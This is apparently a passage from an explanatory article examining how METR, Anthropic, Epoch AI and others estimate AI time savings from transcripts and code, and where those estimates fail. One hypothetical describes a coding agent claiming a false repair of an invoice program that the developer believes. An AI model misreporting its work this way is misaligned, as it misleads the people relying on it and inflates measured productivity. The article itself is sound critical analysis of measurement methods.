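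METR thinks the method can distinguish time savings of 1x, 10x and 100x but can't measure them precisely, which seems reasonable. But an estimated 2x speed-up could easily be no speed-up at all if GPT-5's time estimates are twice as long as they should be.

### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

Even if all the times were accurate, low-value extra work, like the academic's website in METR's survey, could push the time savings factor above the person's uplift. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". The staff member who assessed eight transcripts from the finished code would not have done three and a half of the eight pieces of work without AI. Those pieces made up about 47% of the estimated time for all eight without AI. If they were worth nothing, a time savings factor of 4 would correspond to only about 2.1 times as much useful work.

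People also choose to use AI where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their day. In METR's example, a researcher spends 4 hours coding with a time savings factor of 4 and another 4 hours in meetings, where AI saves no time. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall uplift is 2.5x.

The transcripts could also leave out work where AI helps more. Suppose the researcher replaced two hours of meetings with writing in a chatbot. The overall uplift would exceed 4x if the chatbot made that writing more than seven times as fast, since 16 + 14 + 2 = 32 hours. METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff, but the possibility is one reason to call the upper bound soft.

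The 2.5x also depends on how the researcher divides the day with AI. Suppose they spent 4 hours coding and 4 hours in meetings before they had AI. That old workload would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, an uplift of 1.6x. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) calls the larger figure uplift on new tasks and the smaller one uplift on old tasks. The increase in the value of someone's work should lie between the two if they choose tasks to produce as much value as possible and know how much AI helps with each.

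Estimates of uplift can differ widely depending on the measure. In one of METR's examples, AI makes an engineer five times as fast at writing code but no faster at writing documents. Uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks. In practice, uplift isn't guaranteed to be lowest on old tasks and highest on new ones, because people may choose tasks based on mistaken beliefs about where AI saves time.

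The factor may also be too high because GPT-5 estimated times for an experienced engineer, while people mostly do work they are unusually good at. The gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers suggests how much this can matter. Telling GPT-5 to assume full context should reduce the error, but a model's estimate can't account for how quickly a particular person works.

Finally, GPT-5 may count failed work as successful. METR's instructions treat moving to a new topic without complaint as a sign of success, and GPT-5 tended to count work as successful even when someone simply closed the session. If the developer believed the agent's false repair of the invoice program, they would move on, and GPT-5 might credit the agent with two hours of work. If the developer found the fault the next day and asked for another repair in a new session, GPT-5 could count the same two hours again, because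 it assessed each transcript separately.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

METR took its definition of the time savings factor from a larger study, Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and had Claude estimate how long a professional would need to do each task without AI. These estimates averaged about 90 minutes. Claude also estimated that AI had reduced the time by about 80%, which is a time savings factor of 5.

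Unlike METR, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long tasks took with AI as well as how long they would have taken without it. Claude had to guess from the conversation how long the user had spent typing, reading, thinking, and using the answers elsewhere. An error in either estimate changes the result.

Anthropic first checked whether Claude gave similar estimates when the question was reworded. The log correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.89 to 0.93, which rules out much random variation but does not show whether the estimates are accurate.

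The second check was better because it used recorded times. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 tickets from JIRA, a system for tracking software teams' work, and asked how long each task would take. Claude's estimates had a log correlation of 0.46 with the tracked times, or 0.48 when it was given ten examples first. The developers' own estimates had a log correlation of 0.67. Anthropic calls Claude only slightly worse than the developers, but that description fits the rank correlations (0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers) better than the log correlations.

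Comparing METR's 0.83 with Anthropic's two much lower figures is misleading because METR's measures agreement with other estimates, while Anthropic's measure agreement with tracked times. GPT-5 also had a summary of the work and the finished code, whereas Claude had only a short description of the planned work.

Claude overestimated the time needed for short tickets and underestimated it for long ones. This could exaggerate the savings in short conversations. For example, if a task takes 10 minutes without AI and 8 with it, the true saving is 20%. If Claude estimates 30 minutes without AI, the saving appears to be 73%.

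In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they asked two newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate human times from task descriptions. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates covered too narrow a range and didn't separate the longer tasks well. On Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Cybench records only the fastest team's time, so the estimates may be less excessive for an ordinary expert.

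### Checking the work takes time too

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can't see what people do after a conversation, such as checking and correcting its answers. Estimates that leave out this time can make careless work look efficient. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use a model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft after 6 minutes, leaving the errors for someone else to find. Their time savings factors are 2.6 and 15, respectively.

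Lijo points to a large difference of this kind in OpenAI's results on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper put GPT-5's speed-up at 1.12x to 1.39x after including the time for an expert to review the output and redo any failed tasks. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speed-up to 3.6x, even if every answer were correct.

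METR's windows include some checking, but only if the person types a message during it. Neither study had independent graders assess the finished work for errors. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions and had added a survey. The survey may reveal more about what people do after a conversation, but it relies on self-reports.

Anthropic also used its estimates to calculate that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. To do this, it matched the conversations to a national list of the tasks in each occupation. METR objects that the conversations may not represent those tasks. For example, Claude might save someone 80% of the time needed to translate one paragraph without saving a professional translator 80% of the time they spend on all their translation, because people may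 bring Claude the paragraphs it helps with most.

### Estimating effort from finished code

Epoch AI, a research organisation, adapted METR's method in 2026 to estimate how much work engineers were producing. It studied changes merged into the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the median. It then added up these medians by day for each of 41 core contributors.

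In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these daily totals were at least 24 hours, compared with 2.0% a year earlier. These totals would be strong evidence of uplift if the estimates were accurate, because no one could do that much unaided work in a day. But for a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimates were too high by the same factor, a 24-hour total would represent 9.6 hours, a long but possible working day.

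The rise over time is more convincing than the exact totals, provided that the models' errors stayed similar as the code changed. The models agreed closely about which changes would take longer, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but Epoch AI had no true times to check their estimates against. METR's validation doesn't apply directly, because Epoch AI's models read code changes and their descriptions instead of agent transcripts. The study doesn't measure how long the engineers worked, so it can't give a time savings factor. Epoch AI treats its estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved.

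Kwa (2026) starts with even less information, only Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the researchers' output. His conclusion holds only if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

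### What a randomized trial could test

In February 2026, METR suggested comparing transcript estimates with the results of a randomized trial. METR's *Notes*, its list of research updates, included no such comparison as of mid-November 2026, and none of the other transcript studies includes one.

To test a model's estimates of unaided times, researchers could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, then have the model estimate how long the tasks done with AI would have taken without it. If the model is accurate, its average estimate should be close to the average recorded time for the tasks done without AI.

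The trial could check the average saving but not the saving on each task, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. In Lijo's reanalysis of METR's 2025 trial, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, even though the average effect was a slowdown.

Researchers comparing a transcript estimate with a trial would also have to use the same kind of average in both. Suppose AI lengthens one task from 10 minutes to 20 but shortens another from 10 hours to 5. The total falls from 610 minutes to 320, a time savings factor of 1.9. A regression on the logarithm of time, like the one in METR's 2025 trial, gives the two tasks equal weight and finds no effect, because one time doubled and the other halved. A disagreement between the estimate and the trial could therefore come from the averaging method instead of the model.

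Researchers could test part of the method without recruiting anyone. METR's 2025 trial includes reported times for 110 tasks that developers completed without AI. A model could read the finished code for each task and estimate how long it took, and researchers could compare that estimate with the reported time. This would be a stronger test than METR's 34 comparisons, because someone actually did the work without AI. It would not test whether a model can recognise failed or worthless work in a transcript.
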